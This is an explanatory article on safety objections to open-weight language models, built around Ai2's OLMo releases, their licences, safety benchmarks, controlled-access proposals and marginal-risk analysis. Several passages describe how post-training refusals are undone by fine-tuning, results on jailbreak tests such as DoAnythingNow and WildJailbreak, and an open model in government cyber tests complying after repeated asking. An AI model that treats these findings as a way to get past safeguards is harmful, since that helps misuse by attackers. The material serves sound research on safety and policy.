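# Safety objections to open-weight AI models and the OLMo project's answer

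## What the OLMo project releases, and on what terms

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. OLMo, short for Open Language Model, is a family of open-weight models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, formerly written AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Since February 2024, Ai2 has published the finished OLMo models together with the text it trained them on, the program code, and hundreds of copies saved during training.

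Critics of open-weight release argue that once a model is public, anyone can train away its safeguards, and its maker can neither monitor nor recall it. The OLMo researchers grant that people may use their models to cause harm. They think the benefits of openness still outweigh this risk, because outsiders who can see how a model was built can study its faults and help fix them.

### Weights, training and degrees of openness

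A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. To train the model, the developer has it predict the next word or word fragment (a "token") in real documents and adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve its predictions. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

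Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first uses trillions of tokens of text and produces a base model, which can continue a document but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or decline requests. The second stage, post-training, trains it to do both. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on new examples, and anyone with the weights can do it for any purpose.

In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, the paper that introduced OLMo, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) measured how post-training changed their 7B model. They first fine-tuned it on instructions paired with good answers, some written by people and some by other models. Then they trained it on pairs of answers to favour the better one. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model produces toxic text, the base model scored 81.4%, which fell to 14.4% after the first step and 1.7% after the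 second. Most of the tuned model's restraint on this test therefore came from post-training. Over the two steps, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, rose from 28.3 to 46.2. Ai2 published the base model alongside the tuned ones, so anyone who wants OLMo without the added restraint can download the base model.

An open-weight release may contain little besides the weights. A fully open release adds the training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), people can use and adapt a model if they have the weights, but the other materials also let them reproduce results, trace a behaviour to its origin, and independently check a developer's safety claims.

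Open releases differ in how much they include. According to Groeneveld and colleagues, when OLMo appeared, Mixtral's developers had published its weights and a brief report, MPT's developers had described their dataset but not released it, and Falcon's had released part of their data. The Pythia and BLOOM projects were the most open, releasing data, code and checkpoints. The OLMo team wanted to match that openness with a model closer in quality to Llama 2. The benefits Ai2 claims depend mostly on what OLMo releases beyond the weights, whereas the objections to open release mostly concern the weights themselves, which all of these projects published.

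### The first release

Ai2 released the first OLMo models on 1 February 2024. Groeneveld and colleagues list four 7B versions, which differ in architecture, training method and hardware, and one 1B model. Each was trained on at least two trillion tokens. Ai2 released the final weights, more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps of training, and the measurements logged during training. It also published its training and evaluation code, the data and code for post-training, and the weights of two post-trained models.

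Ai2 also supplied tools that reconstruct the exact order of the training data, so outsiders can find out which documents the model had seen by any given step. Researchers can then compare checkpoints from before and after that step to look for the effects of the documents seen in between. Groeneveld and colleagues say that they did not provide extensive logs of runs that diverged or failed to learn, which would interest anyone studying how training goes wrong.

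OLMo's training text is a corpus called Dolma. Commercial developers rarely describe their training data, and even open models are often released without it. *Dolma* (2024), the corpus's research paper, opens with this complaint. Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues documented the first version of the corpus in a data sheet, *Dolma* (2023). That version held about 3.1 trillion tokens from 5.2 billion documents. About 2.4 trillion of the tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 430 billion were computer code. The rest came from a second web collection, academic papers, out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia.

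Soldaini and colleagues filtered this material before release. In the Common Crawl portion, they deleted sentences that an automatic classifier scored as toxic, about 1% of the data. They masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and removed any page with six or more of them. Toxic language, personal information and copyrighted text probably remain, according to the OLMo paper. Ai2 also offered a form people could use to request the removal of documents containing their personal data.

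### Iz Beltagy's part

The OLMo paper lists 43 authors, beginning with Dirk Groeneveld and Iz Beltagy. Beltagy also co-wrote the Dolma data sheet. *Building an open source LM, with Iz Beltagy and Dirk Groeneveld* (2023), an episode of Ai2's podcast NLP Highlights, introduced the two as the project's research lead and engineering lead. By the time of the release, Ai2 was calling Hanna Hajishirzi, a professor at the University of Washington, the project lead. In Ai2's press release, she compared studying a model without its training data to drug discovery without clinical trials.

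Beltagy had earlier worked on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and Longformer, a design for processing long texts. Beltagy later co-founded Envive, which sells AI systems to online shops, and is its chief scientist, according to the company's biography page, *Iz Beltagy*.

The published notes for the 29-minute podcast episode with Beltagy, from 29 June 2023, list its questions as how one builds a large language model, what it means to open-source one, and what new research that would allow. Risk is not among them, and no transcript appears to be public. No statement on safety by Beltagy alone has been found. Beltagy shares the position in the OLMo paper with 42 co-authors, so it should not be treated as a personal doctrine.

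### The later models

OLMo 2 followed in November 2024 with 7B and 13B models, and a 32B model came in March 2025. According to Ai2 (2025), the 32B model was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models.

With the next generation, in November 2025, the institute changed the spelling to Olmo. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes base models of 7B and 32B, "Think" versions that write out their reasoning before they answer, and a chat model. Ai2 now published what it called the "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and checkpoint on the way to the finished model. The data also grew. Ai2 trained the base models on Dolma 3, a corpus of about six trillion tokens, and released a separate collection, Dolci, for post-training. In December 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, an update at the 32B size, and made its Think model by resuming an earlier training run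 for 21 more days on 224 processors.

The newest models are smaller. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 published Olmicro, five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (weights), along with 1,707 checkpoints. They are for researchers without large computers. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says that training the smallest from scratch takes about a day on one eight-processor machine. Ai2 also ran post-training experiments on these models, but it released only the base models, according to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum. Some of the people behind the earlier generations had left by then, including Nathan Lambert, who wrote about leaving in *Farewell Ai2* on Interconnects.

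### Licences graded by risk

Ai2's first terms were less permissive than its current ones. It released Dolma in August 2023, before any OLMo model, under a licence that its lawyers, ethicists and researchers had written for the purpose. The licence was called ImpACT, for impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. AI2 (2023) told newsletter readers that regulation could help prevent harmful uses of AI but would take time, and offered the licences as a step institutions could take in the meantime.

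The unusual feature was that the terms depended on risk. Most licences treat all datasets alike and all models alike. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks* gives the example of public data and health data, which are both datasets but have very different potential for harm. Under the ImpACT scheme a panel from several disciplines graded each item as low, medium or high risk, and the grade fixed what people could do with it. AI2 set out the differences in a plain-language summary:

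| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the item and build on it privately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on the item itself | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Pass on something built from it | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Obey the list of banned uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dolma received the medium grade. Anyone could use it for free but could not redistribute it unchanged. People could build a new dataset or model from it and share the result if they credited Ai2 and wrote the banned uses into a binding agreement with their own users. They also had to file a short public report on what they had made and its purpose.

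The banned uses appear in full in AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), and the list in AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) is identical, which fits Ai2's statement that the same restrictions ran through all three grades. Users could not apply the material to:

- military weapons, nuclear weapons technology or military surveillance
- generating text without a clear notice that a machine wrote it
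- real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- fully automated decisions without prior checks and safeguards
- predictions about individuals in justice, policing, immigration or asylum cases.

Both texts are second versions, in force from 8 January 2024, so the wording that bound Dolma's first users may have differed. The list is also somewhat odd compared with the worries of people who oppose open weights, since no item covers cyberattacks and biological weapons appear only in a separate clause on export law.

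Ai2's Dolma page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, asked each user for a name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use, then granted access automatically. Ai2 described the reports on derived works as a tool that relied on users' honesty. A user who broke the terms had 30 days to fix the breach, after which Ai2 could end the licence, demand deletion and publicly name the user. These sanctions have force against a university or a company, but they would do little against someone who gave a false name, and Ai2 had no technical means of deleting a copy from someone else's disk.

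### The move to permissive terms

Ai2 had planned to use the ImpACT licences for OLMo in general, and had drafted them to cover model weights as well as data. But it released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute them, with no list of banned uses. The release came less than four weeks after the second version of the ImpACT licences took effect. Groeneveld and colleagues argue in the paper's ethics statement that a stricter licence would not have removed the overall risk, since others had already released comparable models on very permissive terms. Jennifer Dumas, the Ai2 general counsel who led the ImpACT project, is one of the paper's authors.

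For about ten weeks the corpus was therefore under tighter terms than the model that Ai2 had trained on it. Ai2's summary counted a model trained on Dolma as a derivative, so an outside team that trained its own had to pass on the banned uses, while a team that simply downloaded OLMo had no such duty. (The January 2024 legal text is narrower. It speaks of works that count as derivative under US copyright law, and whether a trained model is one of those is not obvious.)

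The Decoder reported that soon after Dolma's release, some critics objected that a dataset with so many licence clauses might be open but was not open source. On 15 April 2024, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a data licence that allows copying, changing and redistribution and requires only attribution. People who had already downloaded the corpus could use it under the new terms without downloading it again, and nobody had to pass on the old restrictions.

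Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains why it changed Dolma's licence. Researchers had used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not foreseen, such as guessing what data closed models had trained on and building multilingual models, and their feedback persuaded Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible licence. The announcement does not reassess Dolma's risks or mention its medium-risk grade. Ai2 repeated that it had removed personal information and hateful content as far as current tools allowed, and called for continued work on potential harms. The change is evidence that the old terms hindered researchers, but not that Ai2 had found Dolma to be safer than it first thought.

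Ai2 has kept releasing its models on permissive terms since then. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* reports that Olmo 3 carries the Apache 2.0 licence, and so does Olmicro.

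## The case against releasing weights, and the proposals for controlled access

Ai2 dropped the ImpACT licence from Dolma in 2024, but critics of open weights would not have relied on it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) leave licences out of their analysis in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, arguing that a developer can hardly trace a breach by someone who has downloaded the model, and that a person planning serious harm will not care about the terms. They object that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the technical means of preventing misuse.

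### Refusals come late in training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage of training and learns to refuse requests near the end. For the 32B Think version of Olmo 3, Ai2 spent about 47 days on the base model and about nine on post-training. In the first step of post-training, about 86,000 of the 2.25 million examples, or under 4%, were chosen for safety. Most of the others taught the model to reason, write code, do mathematics and follow instructions.

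Further training can undo what this late stage added, and researchers have cheaply removed the safeguards of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites evidence that users also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and that standard tests often miss the change.

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. WMDP, one of Ai2's tests, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The 32B Think model got about 60% of them right after the first step of post-training and about 67% in its latest version, 3.1. Over the same period, it became much better at refusing harmful requests. Someone who trained the refusals away would therefore still have access to the knowledge,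 unless the developer had kept it out of the training data.

Post-training cut the first OLMo model's toxic output on the ToxiGen test from 81.4% to 1.7%. The higher figure is probably due in part to the test's design, since each prompt lists ten toxic sentences and a base model tends to continue whatever text it receives. Tuning does not always work this well. When Groeneveld and colleagues compared other 7B models on the same test, the instruction-tuned version of Falcon still scored 70.7%, while Llama 2's chat model scored zero. Because OLMo's base model is public, nobody has to tamper with the tuned model to avoid the effects of post-training.

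Ai2 tested Olmo 3 more widely and now reports results so that a higher score means a safer model. Several of the tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

| Test | Think 7B | Instruct 7B | Think 32B (3.0) | Think 32B (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen: declines to write toxic sentences | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HarmBench: gives safe answers to harmful requests | 75.4 | 94.9 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
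| DoAnythingNow: refuses a well-known family of jailbreaks | 23.4 | 75.2 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| WildJailbreak: refuses harmful requests in disguise | 39.0 | 69.1 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| WildJailbreak: answers harmless requests that look suspicious | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

Ai2 also reports an average over the six safety tests it used during development. The 7B Think model scores 70.7. The 32B Think model's score rose from 68.8 in version 3.0 to 83.6 in version 3.1, which differs only in a longer run of the final training step. In its summary of the update, Ai2 mentions gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following but does not explain the jump in safety. Version 3.1 also refuses more harmless requests.

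Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to weaken the model. During Ai2's post-training of the 7B Instruct model, the score on DoAnythingNow fell from 90.0 after the first step to 75.2 after the last, even as the HarmBench score rose from 87.7 to 94.9.

All ten of Ai2's safety benchmarks test the published models' answers to questions. Seger and colleagues also want testers to fine-tune an open model before release and see how it behaves, because users will alter it. None of the ten benchmarks does this, so a critic can learn little from the scores about the altered copies that the objection concerns.

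### Controls that stay with the developer

Companies also put safeguards around their models. Customers of a closed model send requests over the internet to the company's computers, through an interface called an API. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company can check who its customers are, limit how much they use the model, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also filter requests and answers. If it lets customers fine-tune the model through the API, it can inspect their training examples.

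Someone who runs a downloaded copy avoids all of these controls. The filters are separate programs around the model, so the user can leave them out. The developer has no account to close and can't see the user's requests. Few people dispute this part of the argument. Solaiman's co-authors include staff of Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organisations that support open models, and they too describe locally run models as hard or impossible to monitor.

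The price of hardware keeps some people from running the largest open-weight models. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest of its time, cost at least $200,000. But a personal computer can run a model with eight billion weights, so it can also run the 7B OLMo models. Hardware prices therefore offer hardly any protection against misuse of the smaller OLMo models, although these are also the least capable.

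Hosted models have weaknesses too. People jailbreak them, thieves steal the keys that give access, and monitoring raises privacy concerns for honest customers. Critics argue that hosted models are still safer than open ones because a company that discovers misuse can act. They add that an open release can make closed models less safe. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models to develop attacks that worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

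### Release cannot be reversed

A developer who finds a serious fault in a hosted model can change the model for everyone at once. After an open release, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Seger and colleagues point out that people who want to exploit the fault have a reason to keep using the old version.

This is one reason they doubt the comparison with open-source software, where publication has generally helped defenders more than attackers because many people find and fix bugs. Faults in a language model take more time and money to study, and it is often unclear how to fix them. When someone does find a fix, the faulty version may already be part of many other products.

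Limited releases can also become full ones. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week the weights leaked online. Seger and colleagues expect such leaks to be frequent, because even a large model fits in a file that people can copy and share without trace.

OLMo raises a further issue because Ai2 publishes the training recipe as well as the weights. Seger and colleagues say that releasing training settings and data-preparation code makes a model easier to reproduce. In principle, someone could follow Ai2's recipe and leave out the filtering, but this would be expensive. Ai2 puts the computing cost of its 32B Think model at about $2.75 million, and a person who only wants a model without refusals can download one for free. The recipe would mainly help a well-funded group that wanted to build something different, and such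 a group could probably hire people who already know how to do it.

### Ways of releasing less

Critics have proposed several arrangements between keeping a model secret and releasing its weights. They differ in how much control the developer keeps and how much outsiders can learn.

In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps and watches for harm before each new one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, releasing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. In the meantime, it gave partner institutions access to study the model's biases and look for ways to detect its text. Staged release gives people time to prepare and the developer some evidence about misuse. It works only if misuse of the early versions predicts misuse of the later ones, and the last step is as irreversible as any other release.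 Views of which models need such care have changed since then. The 7B models that Ai2 released outright in February 2024 have more than four times as many weights as the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back for months.

Structured access, an approach associated with the governance researcher Toby Shevlane, lets people use a model through a channel the developer controls. An ordinary API is the simplest case. Seger and colleagues would add special APIs for researchers, who need to see more of the model's workings than customers do. If that isn't enough access, a developer could give the weights to selected people after checking their identity, funding and purpose. It could also mark each copy with a fingerprint to help identify the source of a leak.

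A company that chooses who gets access to its model might favour researchers who are friendly to it, or refuse the kind of access that would expose a fault. Seger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an independent body decide who gets access and how much. They mention the British government's then-new AI taskforce as a candidate.

Their broader recommendations address governments and standard-setters as well as developers. They want a risk assessment before any highly capable model is opened, common standards for releasing each component of a model, and, where the stakes are high enough, government enforcement through liability, licensing or fines. They also say some future models will be too dangerous to open, at least at first. But they did not claim in 2023 that any existing model was too risky, and they thought open release had been clearly beneficial until then.

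Özcan and colleagues turn these ideas into a system of tiers, in which developers may open a model as far as they have shown it to be safe. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without obtaining the weights.

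Özcan and colleagues want common thresholds mainly because each company now decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic, a maker of closed models, warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people build weapons of mass destruction. At about the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that these benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so the example shows that companies act inconsistently, not that DeepSeek's release was dangerous. They also concede that secure access costs money to run and that, under their system, most of the world might never have access to some models.

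### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter urging the government not to crack down on open weights. According to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

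Constantin noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell closed models and would gain most from a crackdown, had not signed the letter. That explanation for their absence soon became less convincing, because OpenAI and Google signed later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August and includes the letter's full text.

Ai2 is not on that list, which does include EleutherAI, Hugging Face, and Interconnects AI, the publication where Nathan Lambert wrote about leaving Ai2. Ai2's absence means little, because in March 2025 Ai2 (2025) had advised the White House to invest in a "truly open ecosystem" of American AI research, which goes further than the letter does.

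The signatories agree with critics that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company's staff. They add that closed models can fail or be breached without the public learning of it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, but Amodei denied that it had ever advocated one and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American companies from using them would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks.

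Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, a danger that doesn't depend on whether they publish the weights. In the statement, Amodei proposes to address it with tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei's second worry is misuse, where he agrees with the other critics that open weights may carry a higher risk. He asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

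Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about who benefits when everyone has a powerful model. He doubts that it will always be the defenders and gives biology as the example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories argue mostly from cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find a weakness and repair it. Both could be right about their own example, which is a good reason to test for particular dangers instead of making one decision for all open models. Amodei asks for such tests in his statement, but he does not say how capable a model must be before testing becomes compulsory, or what result should stop a release.

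### Which proposals would reach OLMo

Few of these proposals would have stopped Ai2 from releasing any OLMo model so far. Their supporters have much more capable systems in mind.

| Proposal | What it covers | Likely effect on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights (Seger and colleagues) | Models whose risks outweigh the benefits of release | None, unless tests found such a risk |
| Risk assessment that includes fine-tuned copies (Seger and colleagues) | Highly capable models | Not clearly required; Ai2 would have to add tests |
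| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | Frontier models above a risk threshold | Weights stay open |
| Mandatory testing (Anthropic) | All "sufficiently capable" models | Probably exempt |
| Reported ban on Chinese open weights | Use by American companies | None on release; possibly some on training |

Amodei welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, entirely from mandatory testing. Ai2, a non-profit institute with a 32B model, would presumably qualify too, though it is neither a start-up nor a university. Özcan and colleagues use size as a rough guide to the capability of open-weight models and warn against treating them all alike. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

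The ban on Chinese models could have hindered OLMo more than any of the safety proposals if it had covered non-profits as well as companies. OLMo is American and would be free to circulate, but Ai2 used Chinese open-weight models to make some of its training data. It used Alibaba's QwQ-32B to write some of the worked solutions from which Olmo 3 learned to reason, and several Qwen models to supply answers for preference training. Under such a ban, Ai2 would have had to find substitutes.

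OLMo's exemption from the safety proposals may also not last. Seger and colleagues define a highly capable model as one that often matches or beats people across a broad range of mental tasks. They avoid the word "frontier" because a model can be dangerous even when better ones exist. By this definition, a project can approach the threshold without making its models larger. On the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the 32B OLMo 2 model of March 2025 scored 0.9%, and the 32B Think model that Ai2 released nine months later scored 78.1%. Skill at competition mathematics is not a dangerous capability, but a rule that exempted models by size would have treated the two models the same.

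## How much risk a small open model adds

Ai2's fullest answer to the worry about misuse is one paragraph, the ethics statement of the 2024 OLMo paper. Part of the defence there is that openness speeds up safety research. The rest concerns how much difference one more model makes, and Groeneveld and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. People may use OLMo in unintended ways that cause harm.
2. Over the past year, other developers have released comparable models under very permissive licences.
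3. A stricter licence for OLMo therefore "would not remove the overall risk in the field".
4. Since openness also brings benefits, the more open option is the best one.

Dirk Groeneveld gave TechCrunch a similar answer when the first models came out. Groeneveld accepted that people might misuse open models, but expected the benefits to outweigh the harms.

The claim about licences is modest, because a stricter licence could reduce a risk a little without removing it. The claim is also only about the choice of licence, so it does not settle whether Ai2 should have published the weights at all.

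No Ai2 publication appears to make the stronger claim that small models add little risk. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* calls safety a technical problem and describes plans to add safety data to OLMo's post-training. In *Trustworthy AI*, an interview for IBM, Nicoud asked Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi about the limitations of openness in larger models, and Hajishirzi replied by criticising the secrecy of closed ones. The stronger claim is therefore an inference, and the OLMo paper contains no measurement that would support it.

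### Six steps for estimating added risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools, such as web search, already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), published in the month of OLMo's release, proposed six steps for estimating it. Its 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which release or host open models. The paper defines an open model as any model with widely available weights, and names OLMo as an example.

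An analyst applies the steps to one kind of misuse at a time. One of the two worked examples is the automated search for security holes in software. Suppose a criminal downloads Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2's 32B reasoning model, for this purpose.

The analyst first describes the threat and the attacker's resources. A lone criminal with one good graphics card might want a model of this size, while a state agency can run far larger ones and has little use for OLMo. Second, the analyst establishes the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had free tools for finding security holes, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it fails. They also have an advantage because they need only one hole, while defenders must worry about all of them. Third, the analyst looks at existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one hole does not expose everything,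 run the same tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

The fourth step is to estimate how much risk the open model adds. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search for security holes with open models. They also doubted that monitoring a closed model would help much, because a company can hardly tell an attacker looking for holes from a defender doing the same. For Olmo 3.1, the most important comparison is with other models the criminal could download, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which is the same size and needs similar hardware. Unless Olmo 3.1 is unusually good at finding holes, it adds almost nothing to what this criminal can already do.

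Fifth, the analyst considers how easily defenders can respond. In this case defenders can use language models too, and researchers had already used one to extend a popular fuzzer. Last, the analyst states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would pay to use them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Under those assumptions, they judged the added risk from open models to be low.

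The same steps can give a different answer. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from open image generators, which let people without any expertise make fake sexual pictures of someone they know. That finding doesn't apply to OLMo's language models, which produce only text, but it shows that the low estimate applies to one kind of misuse and can't be extended to open models in general.

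Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger. The steps themselves provide no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The US government's verdict in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took up the same idea that year on President Biden's orders and received 332 public comments. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, the agency concluded that the evidence did not show either that the government should restrict open weights or that restrictions would never be appropriate. NTIA recommended that the government watch for warning signs, and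 in particular track how long open models took to match closed ones.

NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so its conclusion did not cover OLMo, whose largest version then had 7 billion. NTIA called this exclusion a limitation, because better training methods let newer small models match older large ones.

NTIA used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives, but it added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. The OLMo paper's comparison with similar models therefore gives Ai2 a good answer to the charge that OLMo made things worse, but it doesn't show that OLMo or those other models are safe.

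### OLMo beside other models

Comparable models already existed. On eight tests of common sense and basic knowledge, OLMo's first 7B base model averaged 69.3%. Four of the six similar-sized models that Groeneveld and colleagues compared it with did slightly better, led by Llama 2 at 70.5%.

The table compares three OLMo generations with an open-weight model of the same size that people could already download. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. Ai2 ran the 2024 tests under different conditions, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

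| OLMo model | MMLU | GPQA | Earlier open-weight model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, tuned (February 2024) | 46.2 | – | Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.8 | – |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct (March 2025) | 77.1 | 36.4 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 84.6 | 44.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (December 2025) | 86.4 | 57.5 | Qwen 3 32B | 88.8 | 67.3 |

OLMo trailed a freely available model each time, which supports the argument. But in Ai2's tests, Olmo 3.1 scored 68.1% on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, while the best of the nine other models scored 57.7%. Following instructions is not dangerous in itself. Still, a developer who justifies a release by pointing to comparable models should compare them on the abilities that could do harm, which general exams measure only indirectly.

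The open models available for comparison have also improved quickly. In March 2023, OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 86.4% for GPT-4, then the leading model. Less than three years later, Ai2 released an open model with the same score, although the two organisations tested in different ways. The argument that a release adds little risk when comparable models are already available would have justified every release in between.

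### How far open models trail closed ones

Ai2 compares Olmo 3.1 only with other open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap between the best open models and closed models in cyberattacks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, the model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats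 the simulation results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, occasionally refused a task but complied after they asked again a few times. Price was not an obstacle either, since a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

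The gap may have widened again since then. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would catch up with them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that British and American government testers later placed Kimi K3, a larger Chinese open-weight model, above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the latest closed models.

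AISI's study includes no OLMo model, but its results still support Ai2's case, because a criminal in 2026 can download other models that are almost certainly much better at cyberattacks than Olmo 3.1. The results are less reassuring about open models as a group. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, but AISI's figures suggest that this lead lasts months rather than years.

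### What worst-case tests found

A criminal may also train a model further before using it. OpenAI tested this risk before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. The fine-tuning reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities.

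In biology, the altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the altered model roughly equalled o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1 by three to five points. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

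Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. If anything, their method exaggerated its lead over other open models, because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm. However, they were testing their own company's product, and their cyber results apply to models from mid-2025.

Olmo 3 came out three months after gpt-oss, when attackers could already download gpt-oss and other models. It is also much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models. They recommend only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for releases well below the frontier. Some of them work for Z.AI, but the company gains little from this leniency because its own GLM models are close enough to the frontier to need stricter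 treatment.

An altered Olmo 3 is probably not much more dangerous than an altered gpt-oss, but nobody seems to have checked. Ai2 has published scores on WMDP, but that test measures only what a model knows about weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI used some of the test's questions for training. Ai2 does not appear to have published any test of practical ability, such as correcting a faulty laboratory procedure or breaking into a simulated network.

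### Small additions can accumulate

Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can mislead if people look at each release separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone attempting a certain crime has a 2% chance of success, and that each new open model adds 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who approves any release that adds less than 0.2 points would approve all of the next ten. Together, those models would raise the chance of success to 3%, so 30 of every 1,000 people who try would succeed instead of 20.

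The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring what each release adds. With a limit of 2.5%, the regulator in the example would approve five models and refuse the sixth. Wallace and colleagues, who are not critics of open release, also cite accumulating risk as a reason to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

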